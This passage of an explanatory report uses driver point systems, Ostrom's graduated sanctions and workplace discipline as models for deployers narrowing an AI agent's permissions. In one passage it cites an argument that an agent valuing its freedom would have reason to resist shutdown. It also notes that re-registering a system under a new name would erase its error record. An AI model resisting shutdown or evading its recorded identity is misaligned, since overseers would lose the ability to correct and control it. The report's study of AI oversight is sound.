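# Graduated Sanctions for Drivers, Workers and Pilots as Templates for Demoting AI Agents

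## What graduated sanctions do and what it means to demote an AI agent

Graduated sanctions are responses to rule-breaking or error that become more severe as offenses grow more serious or numerous. Licensing authorities, employers and aviation regulators all use them. A first lapse brings a warning or a small fine, and repeated lapses can end in the loss of a license or a job. Deployers, the organizations that run AI agents, now face a similar decision. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or editing files. The deployer sets what the agent may do and can withdraw some of those permissions when it keeps making mistakes.

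A driver gets a third speeding ticket in a year, and an AI customer-service agent sends a third wrong refund in a week. The driver may slow down because another ticket would mean losing the license. A suspension would, at least in principle, keep the driver off the road, and a safety course might change a bad habit. An insurer can look up the record and raise the premium. A driver who thinks the limit is sensible and the ticket was deserved may obey the limit even when no police are around. Some of these effects have obvious counterparts for the refund agent. The deployer can cap its payments, study the three errors for a pattern, or rewrite the instruction that led to them. It is much less clear what would correspond to dreading the next ticket or thinking the last one was fair.

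### Ostrom's fifth principle and the deterrence condition

The best-known research on graduated sanctions concerns fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who gave the Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), studied how people share resources that any one of them could ruin by taking too much. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, she recalls coding many case studies, including failures and systems that had lasted for centuries, to find the specific rules that led to success. She found none, but the surviving systems shared broader regularities, and in 1990 she published eight of them as "design principles". The fifth is that users who break the rules are likely to receive graduated sanctions, scaled to the seriousness and context of the offense, from other users or from officials accountable to the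 users.

This finding puzzled her. She had spent 15 years on research into policing and knew the economics of crime, which starts from a simple comparison. A person who weighs costs against gains will refrain from an offense when

p × F > g

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the offense. Suppose, with invented figures, that speeding to work saves a driver time worth $5, that 1% of such trips end in a ticket, and that a ticket costs $200. The expected penalty is 0.01 × $200 = $2, so speeding pays. The state could raise the fine above $500, or catch more than 2.5% of speeding trips. It could also let the penalty climb with the record. If a third ticket brings a suspension that would cost the driver $2,000 in lost work and taxi fares, the expected penalty for someone with two tickets is 0.01 × $2,200 = $22, and the same trip no longer pays. Better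 conduct that comes from the prospect or experience of a penalty is deterrence. It runs on the driver's own estimate of p, which may be far from the true one.

The formula assumes that the offender chose the offense, but many sanctioned acts are mistakes. A penalty can still deter carelessness, because people choose how careful to be. If double-checking a form takes effort that a clerk values at $1 and cuts the chance of a punishable error from 2% to 1%, the clerk will do it only if the penalty exceeds $100. Once the clerk is as careful as possible, a heavier penalty won't prevent more errors.

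Ostrom found that in many self-organized systems the first sanction was too small to change the balance of gains and losses from cheating, so deterrence alone can't explain it. She explained it as a way to inform people. Someone who broke a rule by accident or under hardship learns that others noticed, and can infer that they would notice other people's cheating too. That matters because most users will follow a burdensome rule only as long as they believe their neighbors do. A small penalty also shows that the group still trusts the offender and wants only an acknowledgment. Ostrom thought that if an infraction drew no response, cooperation could break down from one user to the next.

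The field evidence for the principle is decent but not overwhelming. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) coded 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's design principles. In 36 cases they could tell both whether graduated sanctions existed and whether the community managed its resource successfully. Thirteen of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions succeeded, against 4 of the 16 without. Success was much more strongly associated with monitoring by users or people accountable to them, with 27 of 28 communities succeeding where it existed and 2 of 10 where it did not. These are correlations from case studies, and a community that is already working well may find it easier to maintain a penalty system. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties formally, but only the successful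 one applied them strictly.

Some of the studies Cox and colleagues reviewed question the principle of graduated sanctions, on the ground that people with strong social ties do not need sanctions. Villagers in one district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend longer negotiating a consensus over water than to set up penalties.

Laboratory experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than case studies can. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (2023), Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens had participants share a common resource and sanction one another with either graduated or strict penalties. Graduated penalties did better than strict ones in the long term. The experiment only partly supported the idea that penalties work better when the group chooses them. All of this evidence comes from people, who remember the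 last round and care what the others think of them.

### Four other ways a sanction reduces harm

Deterrence works through the offender's expectations. Incapacitation prevents harm by making the act impossible, whatever the sanctioned party expects or wants. A suspended license incapacitates a driver only imperfectly, because the driver can still start the car. A payment system that rejects every refund above $100 from a given agent incapacitates it completely for those refunds, provided the agent has no other way to move the money.

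A sanction also produces information about who is risky. Each ticket goes into a record that an insurer, an employer or a court can use to judge the driver. The number of errors in a record has to be compared with the number of decisions, because three wrong refunds out of 30 suggest a broken agent, while three out of 30,000 suggest a very good one. This information prevents harm only if someone acts on it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal analysis of how far the law of agency fits software, makes the same point about monitoring, which identifies problems but does not penalize or prevent them.

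Correction removes the cause of an error. For a person that usually means training, and for an AI agent it means changing the model, prompt, tool or configuration. According to Kolt, the law built its incentives for human agents around motivation, the worry that an executive will serve himself at the shareholders' expense, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, a customer-service agent may give wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation. If Kolt is right, penalties address the wrong problem in many ordinary cases, and when an agent issues a wrong refund, someone needs to find out why.

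The last way sanctions work is by helping people accept the rules as fair. Ostrom tied two of her other principles to this acceptance, arguing that users are more likely to think the rules fair and keep them if they get benefits in proportion to what they put in and have a say in the rules. People who accept the rules follow them even when nobody is watching, so less enforcement is needed. Acceptance also matters among people other than the offender. For example, drivers want to see that reckless ones lose their licenses, and a customer who received the wrong refund may want to know that the company did something about it.

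Kolt argues that fines and confinement would not deter AI agents, because agents do not by default value money or personal freedom. A developer could build in such concerns, but an agent with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest with the people it works for, and an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt is describing defaults, and it would take experiments to find out how a particular model reacts to a threatened penalty.

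The deployer, on the other hand, has budgets, managers and a reputation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) points to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship for harm it caused when the owner is far away or hard to sue. The ship feels nothing, but an owner who wants it back has to settle the claim. Demoting an agent could put similar pressure on its deployer, if someone else imposes the demotion. A deployer that demotes its own agent has mostly chosen to give something up in exchange for fewer errors.

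### What an agent's authority consists of

An agent's authority is what it may do without asking, as set by its tools, data access, spending limits, action rate and the actions exempt from human approval. Demoting an agent means reducing that authority because of its conduct or error record. For example, lowering an agent's spending cap after it issues three wrong refunds is a demotion, but setting the same low cap at launch is ordinary caution.

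Authority can be reduced in small steps because it can be divided into separate permissions. Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager divided property ownership in a similar way, into rights to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others and sell. They found long-lived communities whose members held several of these rights but could not sell. They called someone with only the right to enter an "authorized viewer". An agent that may read order records but not pay out any money is in much the same position. For a refund agent, the permissions might look like this, again with invented figures.

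| Part of authority | Current setting | One step narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Looks up orders, messages customers, issues refunds and store credit | Loses refunds, keeps store credit |
| Data | Reads each customer's full history | Reads only the disputed order |
| Spending limit | $500 per refund | $100 per refund |
| Action rate | 400 refunds a day | 100 refunds a day |
| Actions exempt from approval | All refunds within the limit | Refunds up to $50 |

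Demoting the agent one step means changing one row, and the choice of row matters. Suppose the agent sends 400 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong, whatever their size. If 300 are small, averaging $20, and 100 are above $50, averaging $200, the expected loss is $260 a day, from three wrong small refunds and one wrong large one. If a person must approve every refund above $50 and catches every error, the loss falls to $60, though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. The 100 daily reviews, at two minutes each and $30 an hour, cost about $100. Limiting the agent to 100 refunds a day, with the same mix of sizes, would reduce the loss to $65 but leave 300 customers a day waiting for someone else to handle their refunds.

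The cost of either step recurs daily until someone corrects the agent, so a demotion without a repair gets expensive. The deployer could instead switch the agent off. The common law lets a principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts, end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority, but Kolt notes that terminating an AI agent may be costly or impractical where a lot depends on it. A deployer who can only choose between full authority and none will be tempted to tolerate many errors before switching the agent off.

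### Stateless agents and the record of offenses

Many agents are stateless: they keep no memory between sessions unless the surrounding software supplies it. If a supervisor warns the refund agent on Monday, after its second wrong payment, the warning is gone when the agent starts a new session on Tuesday. In *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for governing knowledge bases that AI agents write together, Johnson (2026) concludes that sanctions on such agents must be access controls that the system enforces, because the designer cannot count on the agent to have learned anything. Johnson still expects a visible sequence of penalties to deter agents that do keep a memory, as well as attentive deployers. For the rest, the same penalties serve as containment, his term for what this report calls incapacitation. The idea is untested, since no sanction was applied in his simulation.

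A deployer can compensate for the agent's forgetting by adding Monday's warning to the instructions that open every session. This changes the prompt, so it is a form of correction. It may well work, possibly because the agent would then have a clearer description of the policy.

A driver knows roughly how many tickets he has, but a stateless agent also can't remember its past errors. Software outside the agent must count them and attach the count to a stable identity, which Leibo and colleagues call addressability. Johnson gives each agent a permanent identifier for this purpose, and notes that banning an identity has fewer social consequences for an agent than for a person. If a deployer could register the same system under a new name, the system would start again with no recorded errors.

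Running many copies of an agent raises a different problem. One driver's third ticket is little evidence about other drivers. But if a deployer runs 50 sessions of one refund agent at once, on the same model with the same instructions, a fault in one session is probably present in the other 49. Narrowing the authority of only the session that made the third mistake would then be nearly useless.

### Four features and one test

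The sanction systems for drivers, workers and pilots have four features that a deployer might copy. Proportionality means that the sanction matches the seriousness and number of the offenses. An escalation ladder is a published sequence of sanctions, each heavier than the last. Expiry means that a past offense eventually stops counting toward the next sanction. A right of appeal lets the sanctioned party contest the decision, which matters most after a false positive, where the flagged violation did not occur.

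Whether a feature of graduated sanctions can work for an agent depends on which of the five ways it works through and whether that way exists for an agent. An escalation ladder deters a driver because he can read it in advance and see the suspension coming. A stateless agent that cannot see its own record cannot look ahead like that. But a published ladder also commits the people who apply it. A deployer that has written down what happens after an agent's third wrong refund has less room to argue at that point that the agent is too useful to restrict. This benefit does not depend on the agent.

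## Driver's license point systems

German law sets out in advance the escalating consequences for repeat traffic offenders. Drivers collect points for offenses and face consequences at four, six and eight points, losing the license at eight. Alonso, Faus, Esteban and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, list 28 countries with some kind of point system. In most of them points add up toward a limit, while in Spain, France and Italy drivers start with a credit and lose it. Klipp, Machata and van Schagen (2013), in *The EU BestPoint project*, compared the European Union's systems and found no two alike, but they describe three common aims, which are to deter offenses, identify repeat offenders and correct their behavior. Researchers have studied all three aims and found quite different results for each.

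### Germany's eight points

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, Germany's federal motor transport authority, keeps a central register of driver fitness. It enters an administrative offense only once the decision against the driver is final, and only if the penalty was a fine of at least €60 or a driving ban. Each entry carries one, two or three points.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Punkt in Flensburg kassiert?*, an explainer from June 2026, gives typical cases. Double parking earns one point if it obstructs or endangers someone. Driving at least 31 km/h over the limit in town or running a light that has been red for more than a second earns two. Crimes that lead to the loss of the license, such as drunk driving, earn three, so the worst offenders lose their licenses without going through the earlier sanctions. The number of points depends on the danger to other people, not on the size of the fine.

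A driver with up to three points faces no further action. At four or five points, the licensing authority sends a written admonition. At six or seven, it sends a warning that the next step is the loss of the license. At eight, it withdraws the license because the driver now counts as unfit to drive. The point system's own sanctions before withdrawal are therefore just two letters. They resemble the small first penalties that Ostrom found in fisheries and irrigation systems, which let people know that someone had noticed their violation.

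Points for more serious offenses last longer. According to Cash.Online's *Schluss mit der Punkte-Masche*, as of July 2026 a one-point entry lasts two and a half years. Entries for two-point offenses and many traffic crimes last five years, and those for some crimes that lead to loss of the license last ten. Each period starts when the decision becomes final, and a new offense doesn't extend it. Before a reform in 2014, new offenses could delay the expiry of old ones. The Deutscher Bundestag bill behind the reform introduced fixed periods to make the system easier to follow. Drivers can now work out when each point will expire.

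A driver with one to five points can also remove one by attending a voluntary course that combines traffic education and traffic psychology, but only once in five years. Drivers with six or seven points may still attend but no longer get a point off, according to the town of Gerlingen.

### One driver's record

Anna, a hypothetical driver, often uses her phone while driving. To keep the dates simple, every decision in this example becomes final on the day of the offense, though in reality this takes longer.

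| Date | What happens | Points without the course | Points with the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2023 | Holds a phone to her ear (1 point) | 1 | 1 |
| November 1, 2023 | Runs a red light (2 points) | 3 | 3 |
| June 1, 2024 | Phone again (1 point) | 4, admonition | 4, admonition |
| August 1, 2024 | Chance to take the course | 4 | 3 |
| March 1, 2025 | Drives 35 km/h over the limit in town (2 points) | 6, warning | 5 |
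| October 1, 2025 | First phone point expires | 5 | 4 |
| February 1, 2026 | Runs another red light (2 points) | 7 | 6, warning |
| June 1, 2026 | Phone again (1 point) | 8, loses license | 7 |

Anna's license depends on whether she took the course, regardless of what she learned there, and on the timing of her offenses. Her second phone point would have expired on December 1, 2026, so if she had made the same call after that date, she would have had seven points even without the course. If new offenses still delayed the expiry of old ones, her first phone point would not have expired in October 2025, and without the course she would have reached eight points in February.

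The register doesn't record how much people drive, so the authorities can't adjust for mileage. This puts professional drivers at a disadvantage, but Klipp and colleagues advise against letting their offenses expire sooner. Their advice is defensible because the harm prevented by withdrawing a license depends on a driver's total errors, and a careless courier can do a lot of harm by driving so much. Errors per kilometer measure only how careless the driver is.

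Weighting offenses by seriousness is also less useful for predicting crashes than it looks. Klipp and colleagues cite an Australian and a German study in which the number of offenses predicted a driver's crash risk better than the number of points. Austria, Denmark and Finland simply count offenses. Alonso and colleagues cite a 1991 Canadian study as evidence that crashes fall when points match the seriousness that drivers perceive. But that study used a statistical model to identify the drivers most likely to crash, so it is poor evidence that the weights change how people drive. Klipp and colleagues report that experts still favor linking points to danger, partly because it shows road users which offenses are worse.

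### Appeals and evasion

A driver can dispute an offense before it counts, because only final decisions enter the register. The federal authority only keeps the record. According to Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt's *Register of Driver Fitness (FAER)*, drivers can request their score, and the local licensing authority decides what to do about it. In a legal commentary on the reformed sanctions ladder, Zwerger concludes that a driver can probably challenge the warning at six or seven points in court without waiting for the license to be withdrawn.

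Two Bavarian cases give an idea of how quickly licensing offices act. In the first (Gesetze Bayern, 2021), the office learned on August 18, 2021 that a driver had reached eight points. On September 7 it wrote to him about the planned withdrawal of his license and gave him until September 22 to respond. In the second (Gesetze Bayern, 2024), an office withdrew a driver's license, ordered him to hand it over within five days and threatened a €500 penalty if he didn't. He sued about four weeks after the date of the order, arguing that the office had miscounted his points. Because the office had ordered immediate enforcement, a driver in his position has no license while the court decides, even if the count was wrong.

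Germany's Federal Administrative Court has ruled that the authority must withdraw a license at eight points even if the driver committed the offense that brought the total to eight before receiving the warning, according to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Zur Entziehung der Fahrerlaubnis wegen des Erreichens von acht Punkten* (2017). This makes sense if eight points are evidence that a driver is dangerous. It would make little sense if the point system existed only to change behavior, since the driver had no chance to react to the warning.

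That evidence is only as reliable as the link between the record and the person. For years German drivers could pay a stranger to take their points. When a camera caught a speeding car, the stranger told the authorities that he had been driving, and falsely accusing oneself of an administrative offense was not a crime. Haufe's *Schwunghafter Handel mit Flensburgpunkten* describes a dealer who claimed in March 2026 to have about 1,000 stand-ins across the country and to close a deal almost every day. He had so many that he could usually find one who looked a bit like the person in the photo.

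The stand-in and the dealer cost a few hundred euros on top of the fine, according to N1's *Njemačka postrožila kazne*, a Croatian report on the German rules. Anna, at seven points, could therefore pay a few hundred euros for another phone call at the wheel instead of losing her license. The arrangement also left the authorities with a clean record for a dangerous driver and a bad one for, say, a pensioner who hardly drives.

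Germany closed the gap on July 1, 2026, when a new section of the Road Traffic Act banned deceiving the authorities about who committed a traffic offense. Drivers, stand-ins and dealers can all be fined up to €30,000, according to auto motor und sport's *Neue Änderung für Autofahrer ab 1. Juli*. The same amendment also gave the authorities six months instead of three to prosecute a traffic offense. The Federal Constitutional Court has since rejected a complaint against the ban, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Punkte in Flensburg verkaufen?*. A deployer would have a similar problem identifying which agent made an error if it recorded errors under an account name that several agents can use.

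### Britain's hardship plea and the rules for new drivers

Britain bans drivers sooner than Germany does, but some can avoid the ban by arguing their case. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a driver who collects 12 points for offenses committed within three years faces a ban of at least six months. The three-year window is the same for minor and serious offenses. Holding a phone at the wheel adds six of the 12 points, compared with one of eight in Germany. Anna's first call and first red light would have put her at nine points in Britain. Her second call, in June 2024, would have brought her to 15, enough for a ban two years before she lost her license in Germany.

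At that stage a British driver can plead exceptional hardship, and a court that accepts the plea can shorten or waive the ban. The Act excludes ordinary hardship and the argument that the offenses weren't serious. The driver also can't rely on the same circumstances again within three years. Typical pleas concern hardship to other people, such as employees who would lose their jobs or a disabled parent who needs the driver for hospital visits.

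The grounds for these pleas have nothing to do with how dangerous the driver is. A successful plea lets a driver keep a license that his record would otherwise have lost him, and a driver who expects to succeed has less reason to fear the twelfth point. But pleas also let courts avoid a penalty that would hurt one family much more than another. Losing a license hurts a rural plumber far more than a retired Londoner with a bus pass, even though points are supposed to be more equal than fines. Alonso and colleagues repeat the common argument that a point is worth the same to rich and poor.

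An AI agent suffers no hardship when it is restricted, but its deployer and customers may. A company that says its refund agent is too useful to restrict is making a hardship plea. The British limits on such pleas seem a sensible model for AI agents, particularly the rule against using the same excuse twice.

New drivers face stricter rules in both Britain and Germany. Under Britain's Road Traffic (New Drivers) Act 1995, a driver who gets six points within two years of passing the first test loses the license and has to pass both the theory and the practical test again. Using a handheld phone at the wheel once is enough to reach six points. Germany has a separate three-step system for its two-year probation, described in the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt's *Rund um den Punkt*. One serious offense or two lesser ones bring a compulsory course and two more years of probation. A second round of such offenses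 brings a warning and a recommendation to see a traffic psychologist, and after a third the driver loses the license.

A strict rule for beginners makes sense even if they are no more careless than others, because they have only a short driving record. In 2011, Norway doubled the points for drivers in their first two years. Sagberg, Ingebrigtsen and Sundfør (2016), in *Evaluation of Norway's driver demerit point system*, report that new drivers' crash risk then fell more than that of drivers in general, and suggest the doubling as a possible explanation. A 2002 British questionnaire study, summarized by Alonso and colleagues, found no significant fall in new drivers' accidents in the first year of Britain's stricter rule but found one later.

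### The rising price of a point

In the deterrence condition p × F > g, the penalty F climbs with a driver's record, and under Germany's rules it climbs steeply. Suppose that losing her license would cost Anna €6,000, and that she expects the police to catch her, on average, once in the next two and a half years for a one-point offense. Suppose also that her existing points last the whole period. If she has n points now, one extra point makes a difference only if she would otherwise finish on exactly seven, so the extra penalty is

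F(n) = €6,000 × P(exactly 7 − n further points)

This probability is e⁻¹/(7 − n)! under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events. When Anna has seven points, the expected cost of an eighth is about €2,200, which is less than the full cost of losing the license because she might well have lost it anyway. The expected cost of another point is about €370 when she has four points and 44 cents when she has none. If the police catch one phone call in 200, the expected cost of a single call is about €11 at seven points, €1.84 at four and a fifth of a cent at zero.

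Point systems should make drivers more careful as they approach the limit and less careful when old points expire. In Norway's register, Sagberg and colleagues found that drivers close to losing their licenses reduced their risk of further violations, which supports the first prediction. In their questionnaire, drivers with many points also reported the largest improvements in their own driving. Violations may have fallen partly because these drivers drove less, or because unusually bad spells tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

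Testing the second prediction requires records of the same drivers before and after their points expire. The nearest evidence in the review by Alonso and colleagues is a French study of more than 13,000 people over more than ten years. Drivers who had managed to get penalties or point losses canceled were more likely to take risks on the road. This fits the prediction, but reckless drivers have more penalties to cancel, so the cancellations may not have caused the risk-taking.

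The effect of a sanction also seems to wear off before any point expires. In a 2003 Canadian study that compared drivers with themselves, the risk of an accident was 35% lower after a sanction, but this reduction had shrunk after two months and was no longer significant after three. The points were presumably still on the record, so the formula doesn't predict this decline, but drivers remember a recent ticket more easily than an old one.

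### Crashes before and after

Most of the evidence compares a whole country before and after it introduced points. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012) pooled such studies from around the world in *Driving licenses based on points systems*. Accidents, deaths and injuries fell by 15 to 20% at first, but the effect seemed to wear off in under 18 months. They linked this decline in effect to a lack of additional enforcement.

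The newer review, by Alonso and colleagues, found more favorable results. They collected 26 studies and pooled 25 results from ten of them. They report that point systems reduced harmful outcomes by about 21% overall, deaths by 10% and non-fatal injuries by 9%. The 21% figure is less reliable than the other two because it combines deaths with traffic tickets and unfastened seat belts. They also weighted the results by sample size, and a single Brazilian dataset on risky behavior makes up more than a quarter of the total. Chance differences between samples explain less than 1% of the variation in results, so the average combines very different effects.

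The study designs are also weak. Only two of the 26 studies followed the same people over time. One of the pooled studies reports that road deaths in Spain fell by 62% between 2005 and 2014, but it doesn't adjust for other changes in those years, such as a tougher criminal code for drivers. A Spanish analysis that modeled other variables estimated that deaths fell by 12.6% over the first 18 months. In one Italian region, emergency visits and hospital admissions fell by 13% and deaths by 7%, and the effect shrank month by month.

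The largest gains from a points system come when a country introduces it, even though everyone then has a clean record and a single point has almost no consequence. Drivers may be reacting to the publicity and the extra police rather than to the escalating penalties. Klipp and colleagues similarly suggest that people at first fear losing their license after just a few offenses, and that this fear fades when the system drops out of the news, friends and family stop talking about it, and drivers rarely see the police.

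Seat belt use in Italy is a partial exception. It rose from 54% to 83% of drivers within three months of the new system and was stable a year later. An officer can see a missing belt from the roadside at any time, unlike most speeding, and buckling up may become a habit more easily than driving slowly.

### Suspension, letters and courses

Studies of individual measures can show which steps in a graduated system are effective. *Problem driver remediation* (Masten and Peck, 2004) combined 35 studies covering 106 interventions that licensing agencies and courts used with problem drivers. On average, the interventions reduced crashes by 0.03 standard deviations and violations by 0.06. License suspension or revocation was by far the most effective, reducing crashes by 0.11 and violations by 0.19. Warning letters, group meetings and individual hearings also significantly reduced both, but handing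 out educational material reduced neither.

These effect sizes look small partly because crashes are rare. If problem drivers average 0.1 crashes a year and crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32 crashes. An effect of 0.03 then means about 0.01 fewer crashes per driver per year, a reduction of about 9%, and an effect of 0.11 means a reduction of about 35%. The conversion is rough and depends on the assumed crash rate, but a small effect size can still mean a worthwhile reduction in crashes.

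Masten and Peck caution that because suspension is meant to stop people from driving, much or all of its effect may come from fewer or more careful trips while it lasts. Suspension, the most effective measure, may therefore work mainly by incapacitation, without necessarily making anyone a better driver. This is fairly good news for applying the idea to software, since suspension depends less on the driver's state of mind than any other step on the ladder.

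Corrective programs do much worse. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 24 randomized trials, 23 in the United States and one in Sweden, with more than 300,000 drivers in total. Twenty of the trials tested remedial education for drivers with bad records. The programs ranged from an advisory letter to multi-session courses.

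| Outcome | Trials | Risk relative to drivers without the course | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offenses | 19 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Crashes | 15 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.01 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.41 |

Educated drivers committed about 4% fewer offenses, and even that gain may come from bias, since the trials were of poor quality and the pattern of results suggested that some unfavorable ones had gone unpublished. The estimated effect on crashes was close to zero, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out even a modest benefit. Letters, group sessions and individual lessons did about equally well. Ker and colleagues counted advisory letters as education, while Masten and Peck found that warning letters work a little. If both are right, warning letters may work because of the threat they carry.

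The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Evaluation der Fahreignungsseminare* (2019) compared 1,649 participants in Germany's driver improvement course with 16,420 similar drivers in the register, matched on sex, age, home region, step in the point system and other factors. Participants accepted the course and it made them think about their driving, but their attitudes and behavior didn't change enough to show up in their later offenses. The drivers had chosen to attend, which could bias the result either way, because volunteers may be unusually willing to change or may just need a point removed from their record.

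Some more favorable results come from studies without a proper comparison group. Spain's national confederation of driving schools reports that of nearly 850,000 drivers who took a course to recover points between 2006 and 2020, 1,850 re-offended. That rate, about 0.2%, is hard to believe under any ordinary meaning of "re-offended". Klipp and colleagues cite a European review of 61 studies in which courses reduced repeat offending by 45.5% on average. However, all of these courses were for drunk or drugged drivers, and many of the studies lacked control groups or relied on volunteers.

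Klipp and colleagues still recommend a ladder of letters, a compulsory course well before the point limit, a license withdrawal of three to 12 months, and a second compulsory course before the driver gets the license back. They want the courses to address attitudes and behavior rather than knowledge and skills. Given the randomized trials, the letters and the withdrawal are better supported than the courses. The trials are evidence against trying to correct a habit with a few hours of teaching, not against correction in general. An engineer who finds the faulty instruction behind an AI agent's wrong refund can change it and rerun the same case.

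The NZ Transport Agency (2019) examined the offense records of all New Zealand license holders from 2005 to 2014 and distinguished two groups. It suggested ways to strengthen deterrence for a substantial group of repeat offenders. For a smaller group that kept offending regardless, it recommended getting better at identifying, suspending and retraining them. The same series of sanctions has to serve both groups, and nobody knows at the start which group a driver belongs to. An early warning letter costs little and helps tell them apart, since the drivers who ignore it are the ones to worry about.

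### Why the gains fade

*How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, gives the standard explanation that a point system's effect will be short-lived if the probability of detection is small or falls. This follows from the deterrence formula, in which the expected penalty is the probability of being caught times the size of the penalty. If drivers first believe that the police catch one offense in 50 and later learn that they catch one in 200, the expected penalty for an offense falls by three quarters, although the penalty itself hasn't changed.

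Weak enforcement also damages incapacitation, through expiry. The number of points a driver carries in the long run is roughly

points = offenses per year × probability of detection × years until expiry

A driver who makes 400 phone calls a year at the wheel collects four points a year if the police catch 1% of them. If points expire after two and a half years, he reaches ten and loses his license. If the police catch half as many calls, he hovers around five points, gets a written admonition, and goes on phoning indefinitely because his old points expire as fast as new ones arrive. The government could bring him back to ten by doubling the expiry period, but a careful driver would then carry the points for a single mistake for five years.

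Correction also suffers when drivers are not caught, because they never reach the step at which the authority offers a course. Klipp and colleagues therefore recommend moderate to high enforcement with automatic cameras and random breath tests, regular publicity about that enforcement, and notifying drivers of new points soon after the offense.

A deployer can log everything an agent does, but it won't detect a wrongly issued refund until someone checks whether the customer was entitled to it. If the deployer reviews 100 refunds a week at launch and only five a week by the summer, the agent's record will improve even if it makes just as many mistakes.

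## Progressive discipline at work

An employer can watch a worker more closely than the police can watch a driver, and has more choice in how to respond to a mistake. Progressive discipline means workplace sanctions that get heavier with each offense. A supervisor decides what each offense deserves rather than adding up points. In a unionized American workplace, the union can take that decision to an arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept. Researchers know a lot about what arbitrators decide but less about how workers behave afterward.

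### From a warning to dismissal

Progressive discipline usually has four steps. The supervisor first gives an oral warning and often makes a note of it. The second step is a written warning, which goes into the worker's file and should state what will happen after another offense. The third is a suspension, usually a few days without pay, and the fourth is dismissal.

Serious offenses skip the early steps. UMass' *Just Cause for Discipline*, a short University of Massachusetts guide, lists coming to work drunk and stealing company property among the conduct that needs no prior warning, because any worker should know that the employer will punish it. In Labor Notes' *Time to Update the Union Handbook on 'Just Cause'*, union attorney Robert Schwartz accepts dismissal for a first offense only in extreme cases, where the worker caused grave damage or will very probably offend again. A thief gets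 no warning because he already knew the rule, whereas a worker who caused grave damage gets none because the employer can't risk a repeat, even if the worker didn't know he was breaking a rule.

Progressive discipline grew out of collective bargaining. American law lets most private employers dismiss a worker for almost any reason or for none, but unions negotiated contracts in which employers promised to discipline workers only for "just cause". During the Second World War the National War Labor Board, which settled labor disputes, encouraged employers and unions to let an arbitrator decide the cases they couldn't settle. Few contracts explained what just cause meant, so arbitrators worked it out case by case and came to expect employers to try correcting a worker before dismissing him.

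In *The Conventional Wisdom of Discharge Arbitration Outcomes and Remedies*, Bognanno, Booth and colleagues (2014) cite a 1995 survey that found "just cause" or "cause" in 92% of union contracts. They estimate that arbitrators hear about 20,000 such disputes a year. Many non-union employers have copied the steps of progressive discipline but are generally free to depart from them.

### Just cause and the seven tests

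Just cause means, roughly, that the employer had a good reason for the penalty and reached it fairly. The best-known attempt to pin this down came from Carroll Daugherty, a Chicago arbitrator, who set out seven questions in the 1960s:

1. Did the worker know the likely consequences of the conduct?
2. Was the rule reasonably related to the orderly, efficient and safe running of the business, and to what the company could properly expect of the worker?
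3. Did the company investigate before it punished?
4. Was the investigation fair and objective?
5. Did it produce substantial evidence of guilt?
6. Did the company apply its rules and penalties evenhandedly?
7. Did the penalty fit the seriousness of the offense and the worker's record?

A "no" to any of these questions normally meant that the employer lacked just cause. Most of them are about the employer's conduct and none is about the worker's feelings, so a deployer could ask itself nearly all of them before demoting an AI agent.

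Schwartz objects that the list leaves out mitigating circumstances, such as poor training or provocation, and progressive discipline, which the overwhelming majority of arbitrators apply. He also thinks the list gives too much weight to the investigation, which takes up two of the seven questions. He knows of no published award that reinstated a worker only because management investigated badly. His own list would require at least one lighter penalty, with a chance to improve, before dismissal for anything short of egregious misconduct.

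The objection about progressive discipline is partly right, because Daugherty's seventh question protects workers against wildly disproportionate penalties. A company that dismissed a clerk with a clean record over a small mistake would fail it. But a penalty can fit the offense and the record even if the worker never had a chance to improve. A clerk with five small mistakes that nobody mentioned to her may have a record bad enough to justify dismissal, and Schwartz's version would still require the employer to tell her about the mistakes first.

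Arbitrators rarely use the seven tests as a set. Cooper, Bognanno and Befort, in *How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*, found them in 176 of 2,055 decisions, or 8.6%. Labor Notes reports this as 8.5% of arbitrators rather than of decisions. In the dismissal cases from the same data, Bognanno and colleagues found that 24 of 74 arbitrators had used the tests at least once. The tests made no clear difference to who won. Arbitrators who used them upheld 57% of dismissals, compared with 52% overall.

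### What 2,055 decisions show

Cooper and colleagues studied Minnesota arbitration decisions on discipline and dismissal from 1982 to 2005, written by 81 arbitrators. The state requires arbitrators on its roster to file their decisions unless a private employer or union objects. Four law students read the decisions and coded 36 items in each. Most earlier studies used published decisions, which publishers select partly for how interesting they are. The Minnesota sample avoids that problem, but it covers only one state, probably overrepresents public employers, and relies on students' reading of decisions that often left out information.

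Employers won outright in 50% of the cases and unions in 21%. In the other 29%, the arbitrator agreed that the worker deserved some discipline but reduced the penalty. In 454 decisions, the arbitrator cited at least one mitigating factor for the reduction.

| Reason for a lighter penalty | Decisions | Share of the 454 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too severe for the offense | 154 | 34% |
| Good work record | 148 | 33% |
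| No progressive discipline | 123 | 27% |
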